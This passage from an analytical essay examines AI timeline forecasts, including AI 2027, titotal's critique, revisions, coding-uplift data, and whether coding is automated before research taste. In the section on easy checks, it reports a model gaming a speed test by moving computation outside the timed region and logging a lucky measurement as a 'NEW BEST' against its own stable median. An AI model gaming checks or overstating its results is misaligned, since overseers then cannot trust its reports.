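The gaps add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. FutureSearch's forecasters thought the step from clean tasks to messy ones, in the third row, was the largest gap, while Jurkovic gave it only three months. Much of their disagreement about dates is therefore over how well skill at clean tasks carries over to messy ones.

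With adjustments for factors outside both models, such as geopolitics and the economy, Jurkovic's median date for a superhuman coder was 2028, with an 80% range of 2026 to 2040. Lifland's median was 2030 and that of three FutureSearch forecasters was 2033, with both ranges extending past 2050. Kokotajlo's median was 2028. All four medians are later than the scenario's date of March 2027.

### titotal's critique and the reply

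The most detailed criticism of these methods came in June 2025 in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by titotal, a computational physicist who went through the code as well as the text. One of the main targets was the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes $T_0$ and each later one takes a fraction $\alpha$ less time than the last, the horizon after time $t$ is

$$H(t) = H_0\left(1 - \frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

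where $H_0$ is the starting horizon. With $T_0$ at 4.5 months and $\alpha$ at 0.1, the bracket reaches zero after 45 months and the horizon becomes infinite. This happens whatever the starting point. An AI with a horizon of one nanosecond would pass a threshold of a trillion years in the same 45 months. The original model also fixed $\alpha$ at exactly 10% in every superexponential simulation, although few numbers in it matter more.

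titotal found the arguments for this curve weak. The faster doubling since 2024 might be a one-time gain from training models to act as agents. Lifland and Jurkovic also thought that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks takes less new skill than going from one day to two. titotal doubted that this holds for language models, which learn from examples, because there are far fewer worked examples of year-long projects than of short ones. A third argument was that companies now release models sooner after training them. As titotal pointed out, this would make the growth in released models look faster than the real growth, so it counts against the curve.

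With the speed-up from AI help included, the median superexponential curve also did not match METR's historical data, and even the curve labelled exponential bent upwards. titotal then fitted two other accelerating curves to the same 11 data points. They fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

Another problem was the model's *intermediate speed-ups*, its allowance for AI help before the SC arrives. When titotal ran the formula backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic estimated that the AI tools of 2022 to 2024 had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. titotal also found that the second method's simulation did not use the curve that Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted to RE-Bench scores. Instead, each forecaster had entered a date by judgement.

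Finally, titotal examined a graph of time horizons on the *AI 2027* website. According to its caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, but the forecasting model used 10%. The graph showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two oldest models in METR's data. The forecasting model had not produced the curve. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander had nonetheless shared versions of the graph as a prediction to compare new AI systems with.

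Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, conceded several of these points and awarded titotal $500. He agreed that the graph did not represent the model's typical path, dropped the argument about release dates, and accepted that the text should have said the RE-Bench dates were judgements. He also thought it plausible that the RE-Bench step should have been left out of the model.

He defended using judgement where data ran out, and he still thought an accelerating curve was plausible, especially for long tasks. Going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks seemed to him much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. His May revision had moved the two methods' medians for his settings to 2029 and 2030, but it still left roughly a 25% to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

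titotal was right that the data could not single out the curve that made 2027 look likely. But the critique does less damage to the idea that superhuman coding might come soon. To show how many stories fit the data, titotal drew six curves without endorsing any of them. Five reach Jurkovic's threshold by 2031, and the sixth levels off and never does. Readers who trust the METR trend at all are mostly choosing among dates within a decade. titotal's more basic doubt was whether the time horizon measures what makes a good human researcher, and no choice of curve can answer that.

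### The revisions of December 2025 and early 2026

With Lifland's settings, the new model of December 2025 forecast a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the old time-horizon method's date of January 2027. If the old method had used a steady doubling time, it would have given September 2028, and the delay would have been a little over three years.

The AI Futures Project attributed about two of the five years to a smaller effect of AI help before the SC arrives. The old model did not account for software improvements getting harder to find, and it overestimated how much AI would help along the way, with about half of that overestimate due to a bug. Another year came from slower expected growth in computing power and staff, and another from counting the chips needed for experiments, which the old model had left out. The last year came from new parameter values, mainly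 because the 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than Lifland had assumed.

The largest correction was therefore to the intermediate speed-ups, one of the parts that titotal had criticised. Changes to the model moved the date more than anything that had happened in AI since April. This is a reason for caution about all of these dates, since a forecast that can move by five years through improvements to its model may move again.

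The new model still used the time horizon to predict when the AC would arrive, which made Kokotajlo nervous. He did not know whether an AC would need a horizon of one month or a hundred years. He thought the people METR timed on its longer tasks were more skilled than those it timed on the short ones. Because of how METR fitted its curve, a model's measured horizon could even fall when the model improved on some tasks. Longer tasks also cost more to build and to time, and he worried that METR might have to stop measuring by 2027.

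He preferred an accelerating trend because steady doubling never reaches an infinite horizon. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, if a horizon is the length of task beyond which a company would do better to hire a person. Switching to steady doubling, with his other settings unchanged, delayed the AC by five years, to 2034.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from February 2026, pointed out that changing one of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters could move the AC from 2028 to 2049. That parameter, the $\alpha$ that titotal had singled out, sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. The note suggested that the time horizon was too poorly defined to pin the parameter down, and that estimates of how much AI speeds up work would narrow the range.

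The note presented a model with eight parameters that does not use a time horizon. It tracks the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and assumes that the tasks left to people limit how fast research goes, like the remaining 30% in Aschenbrenner's example. The median simulation passed 99% automation in 2032. This is fairly close to the AI Futures Project's dates at the time, but it gives no evidence for the order of their milestones, because the model treats coding and research taste as a single skill. The share of automated tasks also never reaches 100%, by design, so the model has no point at which a company could do without its coders.

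By April the dates were moving earlier instead of later. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from 2032 to mid-2030. METR had revised its tests, and new models had kept to the fast trend seen since 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Lifland attributed the difference to Kokotajlo giving less weight to a return to slower growth. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

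### Extrapolating coding uplift

In December Kokotajlo had written that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate, if only the data existed. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, adopted it in August as their favourite method. Uplift is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it, so an uplift of 1 means no help at all. What they assume grows exponentially is therefore the uplift minus 1. If it doubles every $D$ months, the time until the AC arrives is

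$$t = D \log_2\!\left(\frac{U_{\text{AC}} - 1}{U_{\text{now}} - 1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at the AC, and a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the AC in May 2028. If the present uplift were only 1.2, uplift minus 1 would start at 0.2 and need 6.6 doublings, or 33 months, which would put the AC in May 2029. The next table varies one or two of the three estimates at a time.

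| Present uplift | Uplift at the AC | Doubling time | Time until the AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | 21 months |
| 1.2 | 20 | 5 months | 33 months |
| 1.04 | 20 | 5 months | 44 months |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | 25 months |
| 2 | 20 | 3.5 months | 15 months |
| 4 | 20 | 3.5 months | 9 months |

The values come from the update. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April 2026. The full AI Futures Model gives a median uplift of 32 at the automated coder (AC) milestone. The resulting dates run from mid-2027 to spring 2030, a far narrower spread than the 21 years that varying a single time-horizon parameter could produce. If the present uplift's excess over 1 were half as large, reaching the threshold would take only one more doubling, and even a much higher threshold would add only a few months.

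The doubling time is the weakest of the three numbers. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies doubling every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the newer survey concerned an unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview. Employees probably exaggerate, but consistent exaggeration would not change the doubling time much. A bigger worry is that the two surveys are not comparable, because the earlier figure is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who both sensed slower growth.

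A commenter on the update raised a deeper objection: making programmers faster does not show that a company can do without them, because any multiplier applied to zero programmers still gives zero. Lifland and his co-authors had assumed that the two were linked. The reply was that AI is gradually taking over more of the coding, so uplift can be used to measure how close it is to doing all of it.

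This reply does not address a variant of the 20-day project. When the AI could do the difficult part slowly, it was an AC and gave an uplift of about 20. If it could not do the difficult part at all, people would still finish the project in one day with its help, so the uplift would be the same, but the company would still need every coder. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that AI eventually learns every coding task. That is reasonable in the long run, but it means that uplift data alone cannot show when AI will learn the last tasks. The commenter later added that the error could also run in the other direction, because managers could turn to AI instead of employees well before uplift reached 32.

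The full model also lets uplift grow faster as AI takes over more coding and speeds up research. Another commenter quoted the model's uplift-based median for the AC under Kokotajlo's settings as October 2027, with a 10% chance by November 2026 and a 90% chance by May 2031. The simple calculation gave May 2028.

The update added a third method, which extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to the level the forecasters expect when the AC arrives. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on an index of AI capability. Several commenters distrusted this method because a company can sell more AI without getting closer to AI that works without human coders.

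Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. A comparison of real events with the pace of *AI 2027* pointed to a similar time. The agreement is some evidence for the date, but the methods are less independent than they look. The same person chose the inputs for all three, and they share most of one model's structure. The authors acknowledged that they might have favoured values that confirmed their views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his own values.

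Lifland set his date later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Halstead found the model's 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 too confident and lowered it to 60%, with 80% by January 2035. He also suspected that unreliable judgement and aims might hold the AC back, because growth in uplift could slow if AI's coding improved faster than its reliability.

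### The forecasts of November 2026

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) superseded all of these dates less than three months later. It reported on 10 November that every author now expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to arrive during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo had made the earliest forecast in the group, a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029.

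The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. The AI Futures Project worked out that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

The update gives no separate date for the AC, but a SAR must also qualify as an AC, so a forecast of a SAR in 2027 implies an AC by then. The next table shows how the forecasts have changed. Entries are medians unless marked otherwise.

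| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SC | 2028 | 2030 | Jurkovic 2028, FutureSearch 2033 |
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | – |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | AC | October 2027 (uplift method only) | – | Halstead: 60% chance by January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR, and so AC | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | Halstead: likely in 2027 |

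The rows are not directly comparable. The milestone changed in December from SC to AC, which is easier to reach, so the dates understate that month's delay. It changed again in November, from AC to the harder SAR, so the latest shift is larger than the dates suggest. Jurkovic and the FutureSearch forecasters did not take part in the later updates, so their dates of 2028 and 2033 still refer to the original superhuman coder, with its 30-fold speed and 30-fold numbers.

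## Why coding is expected to be automated before research judgement

The AI Futures Project expects AI to master coding before it can choose experiments well. In their takeoff supplement, Kokotajlo and Lifland briefly defend that order. They write that examples of code are plentiful, and that companies can generate more artificially because code is easier to evaluate than a choice of experiment. There is also a commercial reason, since AI companies sell coding tools and use them in their own work. These reasons are separate and lead to somewhat different predictions.

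### Checks, data and money

Companies train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. A computer can check whether code succeeds by running tests that it either passes or fails, but there is no such test for a choice of experiment. Suppose the researcher who wants to begin training with easy text has tests for her sorting code that take a minute to run. In the two days that her experiment takes, she could test 2,880 versions of the code, one after another, while the experiment would give her only one noisy result about her idea.

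If AI is better at coding than at research judgement because code is easier to check, it should also do well on research that has a clear score, and badly on engineering that doesn't, such as keeping a large program easy for other people to change.

Coding may also be automated first because AI has more examples of it to learn from. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports roughly a billion commits, or saved changes to code, on GitHub in 2025, and 275 million a week by mid-2026. AI tools now write much of this code, so the figures overstate the number of human examples, but that number is still enormous. Scientists record much less of their judgement. Papers describe the experiments that worked and seldom the ones that were considered and rejected. If this explanation is right, AI should be best at the kinds of programming with the most published examples, whether or not anything checks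 the results. Its weakness at research should also shrink once companies start recording how their scientists make decisions.

The commercial premise is about where companies put their effort, so if it holds, coding should lead even if research judgement is no harder to teach. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) reviewed the leading companies that October and found that only Anthropic was focusing heavily on speeding up internal research with coding agents. OpenAI had built a coding agent, Codex, but had moved strongly towards consumer products such as its Sora video app. Google DeepMind had always invested in its developers' productivity and had not changed course. FutureSearch took this as light evidence that a takeoff driven by AI research would come much later than in *AI 2027*.

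A scenario about a single leader needs only one company, though. FutureSearch replied that Anthropic was also the company most likely to slow down for safety reasons. That is a fair point about the dates of the milestones, but it doesn't change their order, since slowing down would not by itself lead a company to automate judgement before coding.

### Very large tasks with easy checks

The best evidence on checking comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who found that AI could manage far longer software tasks when the results were easy and inexpensive to verify. In early 2026 he gave AI agents two software projects that he thought would take between 3 and 30 person-years. He wrote an hour or two of guidance and built software to coordinate the agents. They completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One result matched or came close to a large closed-source product in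 some respects, though it had bugs and lacked some features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its type. Both had low-quality code.

Agents seemed especially good at replacing an existing program with a faster or more secure version. This fits the premise that work is automated sooner when its results are easy to check, because an agent can test the new version by running both programs on the same input and comparing their outputs.

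Greenblatt's explanation is that the AI writes a set of tests, runs its code against them, fixes what fails, and continues for as long as the budget lasts. A bad decision then wastes time but doesn't ruin the project, because a later test will expose it. Checking therefore helps both during training and while the AI works. His impression is that performance drops sharply when the AI can't check its own work, even if the company can still grade the answers during training. The further drop when the company can't easily grade them either is much smaller. The usual argument emphasises easy grading during training, but if he is right, the AI's ability to check its own work matters more.

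He reports that taste and judgement lag behind and are improving substantially more slowly than AI's general ability to act as an agent. This includes taste in software design, which he often found to be the main obstacle in loosely specified coding tasks. One possible reason is that judgement comes mostly from pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, where he thinks progress is two to three times slower than in AI overall. When he tried to automate small safety research projects, the agents could do pieces that would take a person a day to a few weeks. Their biggest problem was making poor choices or rating something as good when it was not. He often compensated by having them do the project much more thoroughly, which added a lot of low-value work.

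In another trial, he gave the agents an AI research task whose results were easy and cheap to verify, like those of the software projects. This helps to separate the difficulty of checking results from the difficulty of having ideas. The agents made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress. They were poor at finding good ideas, deciding which to investigate, and dividing their time, and they mostly tried to make gains by tweaking. A lack of checks cannot explain this. However, the comparison isn't clean, because other people had already made the easy gains on what he asked the agents to improve.

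Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic reports that the average speed-up rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The company warns against treating the 52-fold figure as a real-world gain, because it depends on how slow the starting code was.

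A model can also pass an automatic check without doing the intended work. In this test, Mythos Preview sometimes moved the computation outside the timed part of the program, and Anthropic had to discard those runs. In another optimisation job, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly reruns of identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement. It had a precise score but misjudged what the score meant, recording 7.473 microseconds as a "NEW BEST" although its own notes gave the stable median as about 7.58.

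### Do programmers work faster?

METR's first randomised trial found that AI slowed programmers down, although they should be getting faster if AI is taking over coding. Between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers did a randomly chosen set of their tasks with AI and the rest without. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. According to METR, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust programmers' reports of their own speed.

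The tools have changed so much since then that the trial is now mainly of historical interest. In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, which correspond to working about 1.2 and 1.04 times as fast. Both confidence intervals include zero effect.

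METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and the pay had fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. People who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to recruit developers who will work without it, and those who refuse are the ones most needed in the experiment.

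METR has also estimated the gains from AI with methods cheaper than a trial. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to review 5,305 records of work that seven METR technical staff did with Claude Code, and to estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The implied time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, depending on the person. The paper treats these figures as a soft upper limit because the true gain in productivity is probably much lower. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that their work in March 2026 was twice as valuable as it would have been without AI, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. METR staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

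The highest figures come from the Anthropic surveys behind the AI Futures Project's uplift forecast, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The starting figure is debatable, because a separate Anthropic survey of 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 found a self-reported gain of 50%, or an uplift of 1.5. Measured from 1.5, uplift minus 1 rose sixfold instead of twelvefold, which is one doubling fewer. The final figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, whose median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

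In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guesses that the productivity gain from AI was much lower than 4x, at about 1.55x for all technical work and 1.75x for research engineering. Part of the disagreement is over what "4x more productive" means. An employee might need four times as long to do last week's work without AI, but some of that work may have been worth doing only because AI made it quick. Greenblatt asks how much faster the staff would have to work at everything, including meetings and thinking, for the company to give up AI in exchange. If that number were really 4, he says, his median forecast for the automated coder would move from four years away to about 1.3.

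The amount of code merged is a check that does not depend on anyone's impressions. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and in the second quarter engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. METR points out that such an increase would be impossible if research needed code and human thought in fixed proportions. In that case, a researcher who used to spend half her time coding could at most double her thinking time, and so use at most twice as much code. Either the extra code partly makes up for scarce judgement, as in Greenblatt's over-thorough research projects, or much of it is worth little.

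Some of the extra code people write with AI is surely worth little. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. METR staff also use AI to produce things they would never write by hand, such as a tool for drawing the links between a project's tasks. The METR note allows for AI speeding up routine code more than critical code, and its central estimate is about 2.5 times the research output per person. That estimate is the author's opinion, and others at METR disagree.

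Although the exact speedup is uncertain, coding has sped up more than research as a whole, as we would expect if coding were automated first. In April 2026 Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview had sped up its overall progress less than twofold, despite the fourfold survey result. But a shortage of chips would produce the same pattern, and Anthropic cites compute as a reason for the gap. So while the uplift figures are good evidence that AI helps with coding, they only weakly support the claim that it is worse at choosing experiments.

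### Doubts about coding agents

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that the industry was over-predicting. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what would take a decade, he replied, "Actually making it work." FutureSearch considered this a better argument against short timelines, at least for experts, than its own points about commercial distractions. Karpathy also called AI agents "slop" that month. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Karpathy was calling them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession" two months later.

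Karpathy's change of mind is some evidence about AI coding, since he writes a lot of code and had been publicly sceptical, but it is weaker evidence that companies will soon need no programmers. Wiblin finds the recent signs of acceleration impressive but less decisive than they look, and notes that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026) made a smaller change, moving its forecast for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031. It still described March 2027 as unlikely. Much of what impressed its author was Mythos Preview's skill at hacking, which Anthropic attributed to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Coding ability carried over to hacking in this case, but hacking has an unusually clear test of success, since an attack either gets into a computer or does not.

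It is less clear whether the skill carries over to ordinary engineering. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog cited a METR finding that maintainers, the people responsible for a software project, would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests on a popular benchmark. The tests evidently missed much of what the maintainers wanted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes under the automatic grader, but only about 8 minutes when maintainers judged the work.

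Sonnet 4.5 is a 2025 model, and Anthropic's later figures are much better. On its staff's most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though success was graded by another Claude model. Many of the company's engineers thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but roughly as good by May 2026, though Anthropic says its staff do not fully agree on this.

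Engineers, like researchers, are still needed for work that the models cannot do. Anthropic asked 18 people about Mythos Preview in April, and one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. The weaknesses they named included taste, checking its own work, and managing an ambiguous task for a week. Anthropic wrote that a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, "remains well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers".

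Moravec's paradox raises a more general doubt about this order. Computers turned out to be good at things people find hard, such as chess and algebra, and bad at things toddlers do without effort, such as walking across a room. How hard a task feels to people is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. Research taste may seem profound only because few people have it. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite the paradox as a reason the first superhuman coder might already be a superhuman researcher.

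The case for coding being automated first depends on checks, data and money, not on how hard coding or research judgement feels. Outsiders can examine these factors, which makes the case better than a guess, but someone still has to judge how much easy checks matter. AI has already acquired some skills that have no obvious automatic check. Anthropic gives the example of explaining why a joke is funny, and suggests that research taste may be another ability at which models fail for a time and then succeed.

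### Coding ahead of judgement, or checkable work ahead of the rest

Most of the evidence that coding will be automated before research judgement comes from comparing coding that can be checked with research that can't. Examples of research with a clear score, and of coding without one, would help show whether the difference that matters is the type of work or whether it can be checked.

An Anthropic project published in April 2026 comes close to the first. Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem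 and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

An outside group had a similar experience with an early version of Mythos Preview. The model rediscovered four of the five main insights behind an unpublished machine-learning task, while the previous model had found two. The testers still saw it judge poorly which of its ideas were good and draw overconfident conclusions. Anthropic adds that the task may have been unusually easy to verify.

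The table lists these results with the others. The last entry comes from a test in which Claude proposed the next step in a real research session and another Claude compared the proposal with the human's choice.

| | Results easy to check | Results hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 to 12 months of useful work on large projects (Redwood Research) | About half of test-passing changes not fit to merge, older models (AI Futures Project commenter) |
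| Choosing what to try | 97% of the gap closed on a set problem (Anthropic); about a week's progress on a well-optimised task (Redwood Research) | AI's next step better than a strong human choice about 20% of the time (Anthropic) |

These measurements have no common scale and come from different people testing different models. Even so, AI looks strong at some research when there is a score to aim for, and noticeably weaker at coding when there isn't. This pattern better supports the claim that checkable work will be automated before uncheckable work than the claim that coding will be automated before research. Greenblatt's optimisation trial is the main sign that the need for new ideas also matters. The agents could easily check their results but still ran short of ideas, and most coding requires fewer new ideas than most research.

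The distinction affects how long the stage between automated coder and automated researcher would last. An automated coder also has to do the coding that no test can grade. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the example of writing secure, clean code that faithfully captures what the supervising scientist intended, and suggest that whatever method teaches AI to do that might also teach it to do research "with a bit of extra tinkering". In that case, AI would take over the checkable parts of both jobs early, and the last programmers and scientists would keep their jobs largely because their remaining work is hard to check. An AI that could replace those programmers would already have much of a researcher's judgement, and would mainly lack good ideas.

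## Research taste and the step from coder to researcher

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) does the whole job of the best human AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland require the same 30-fold speed, 30-fold numbers and breadth of expertise as for the superhuman coder (SC), but measure them against the company's best researchers instead of its best coders. The main ability that an SAR has and an SC may lack is research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results.

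### Two teams with the same coders

Taste is easy to confuse with other things that make a researcher productive. Two hypothetical teams at one company are both trying to improve a small language model's score. Their coders are equally good, they have read the same papers, and each team uses all of its chip time, which is enough for 20 runs.

The first team lists ten settings, tries two values of each, and keeps every change that raises the score. The second team first runs identical code three times to learn how much the score varies by chance. It then looks for what wastes the most training, suspects repeated web pages, and tests that on a tenth of the data. It drops two other ideas within hours because the early results look poor. After ten runs, it has the score that the first team will reach after twenty. With everything else equal, the second team's better choices have had the same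 effect as doubling its chips.

If half of the first team's runs had crashed, its problem would have been coding. If it had spent a week on an idea that specialists already knew was useless, it would have lacked domain knowledge. If it had stopped after 12 runs, it would have lacked persistence. These abilities are hard to separate in practice, because someone who knows a field well also tends to pick better experiments in it.

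To estimate how much taste matters, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go at a company where everyone was as good as its best person than at one where everyone was as good as its median person. The median answer was 6.25 times, against the 4 times that the two forecasters had guessed beforehand. Experiment selection alone accounted for a factor of 3.25. If the factors multiply, everything else, including coding, accounts for

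$$\frac{6.25}{3.25} \approx 1.9$$

Eight friends' answers about hypothetical companies cannot support a precise number, and researchers may overrate the skill they most admire in each other. But the answers show why automated coding might leave human scientists with plenty to do. If an SC gave every company the same excellent coding, a company of median scientists would still, on these figures, progress only about a third as fast as a company of the best ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland also believe that AI could eventually be at least 1,000 times better than the best people at choosing experiments. They infer this from the observation that returns to skill do not seem to fall off sharply at the top of the human range, and have not measured it.

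Strong coding can partly make up for weaker research taste. OpenBrain's first superhuman coder (SC) ranks at the 25th percentile of the company's scientists in research taste, but it codes so well that it is worth more overall than a median researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that AI would match the median researcher's overall value up to three months before it became an SC.

### What a superhuman coder might still lack

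Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the possibilities by what the first SC would be missing. The times in the table are human-only times.

| What the first SC lacks | Chance | Human-only time to a SAR (80% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Little or nothing | 15% | 0 years |
| Training in research skills, no costlier than its training in coding | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) |
| Training in research skills, and much more compute for it | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |
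| Something that only a scientific advance can supply | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |

The 15% allows for Moravec's paradox, since research skills may prove no harder for a machine than coding.

The most likely difficulty, with a total probability of 55%, is that the SC has never practised research. Engineers would then have to build exercises for it. The SC might lead a team of other SCs in trying to replicate a paper or beat the best published result. It might predict the outcome of an experiment before running it. Or it might have to name the most promising breakthroughs of the past six months without knowing anything about that period. If such exercises need no more compute than the coding exercises did, the remaining work is to design, build and test them. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this would take human engineers one to four years.

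The exercises could also require far more compute. An AI might learn to code from medium-sized projects that last simulated months, but need to work in large teams of agents through simulated years to learn to do research. With no new chips, the company would have to wait until better algorithms brought that training within its compute limits, which is why the estimate rises to about five years.

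Some of the exercises can't be graded reliably. Unlike a successful replication, a breakthrough can take years to recognise. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that this could be a "huge conceptual blocker", and the case for a scientific obstacle rests largely on it. Existing methods might teach an AI only when someone can identify the right answer. They might also need more examples than research can provide, since scientists often have to learn from a handful of experiments.

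Even then, the two forecasters expect people to need years and not decades. Their precedent is game-playing AI, which they say took about a decade to get from AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, to EfficientZero, which learned from far less data. (AlphaGo first beat a professional in 2015 and EfficientZero appeared in 2021, so the real figure is nearer six years, which helps their case.)

They also assume that the SC arrives in March 2027, and argue that most obstacles big enough to block a SAR that year would have blocked the SC as well. This argument is persuasive for general weaknesses, such as losing track of a long project, but much less so for a lack of right answers, which could hold back research without affecting most coding.

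Excluding the 15%, they summarise the three remaining cases as a median of 4 years, with an 80% range of 1.5 to 10 years. A later calculation in the same supplement uses 20 years as the upper end. The median falls to a few months in their simulation, where AI does much of the work.

These chances were guesses in April 2025. Since then, several groups have measured parts of research taste directly.

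### A test of experiment choice

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark from P-Zero Research, has a setup that closely resembles the story of the two teams. A human expert or an AI model acts as the Researcher and describes experiments in words. A separate AI agent, always running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the results. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip use or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first.

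The eight tasks are secret so that no model can train on them, but the paper includes an example that Jaffe and Sherburn did not use. The Researcher gets 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and chooses 500 million to train a small model. The model must predict unseen text in all nine languages, and each counts equally. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so the Researcher must decide how often to repeat the scarce text and how much low-quality text to filter out of the rest.

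Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with experience related to their tasks, and paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours first. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret them. The main measure is the *compute multiplier*, which compares how much chip time an expert and a model need to reach the same score:

$$M = \frac{\text{expert's chip hours}}{\text{model's chip hours}}$$

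If an expert needs 40 hours and a model needs 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored a multiplier of 2.3 against the best expert attempt on each task, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changes the result. Opus 4.8 was close to parity at 0.84, and GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after.

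This fits poorly with *AI 2027*, in which human scientists still contribute by selecting experiments after AI has taken over the coding. Here AI overtook good experts at a large part of experiment selection while companies still needed their coders.

However, the experts were not the world's best researchers, who are the standard for a SAR. Each task had three experts on average, and the best of three people picked at random is typically around the 75th percentile of their group. A model's multipliers also often differed between tasks by a factor of ten or more, which the average does not show.

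A multiplier of 2.3 can reflect a much smaller difference in the quality of the results, because small differences in quality become large differences in time when progress flattens out. If an expert spends the last 20 of 40 hours gaining the final 5% of the score, a model that is about 5% ahead at the halfway point has already matched the expert's final result, so its multiplier is 2. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared final scores and ignored compute, they found no significant acceleration. The models' final scores, relative to the experts', doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period.

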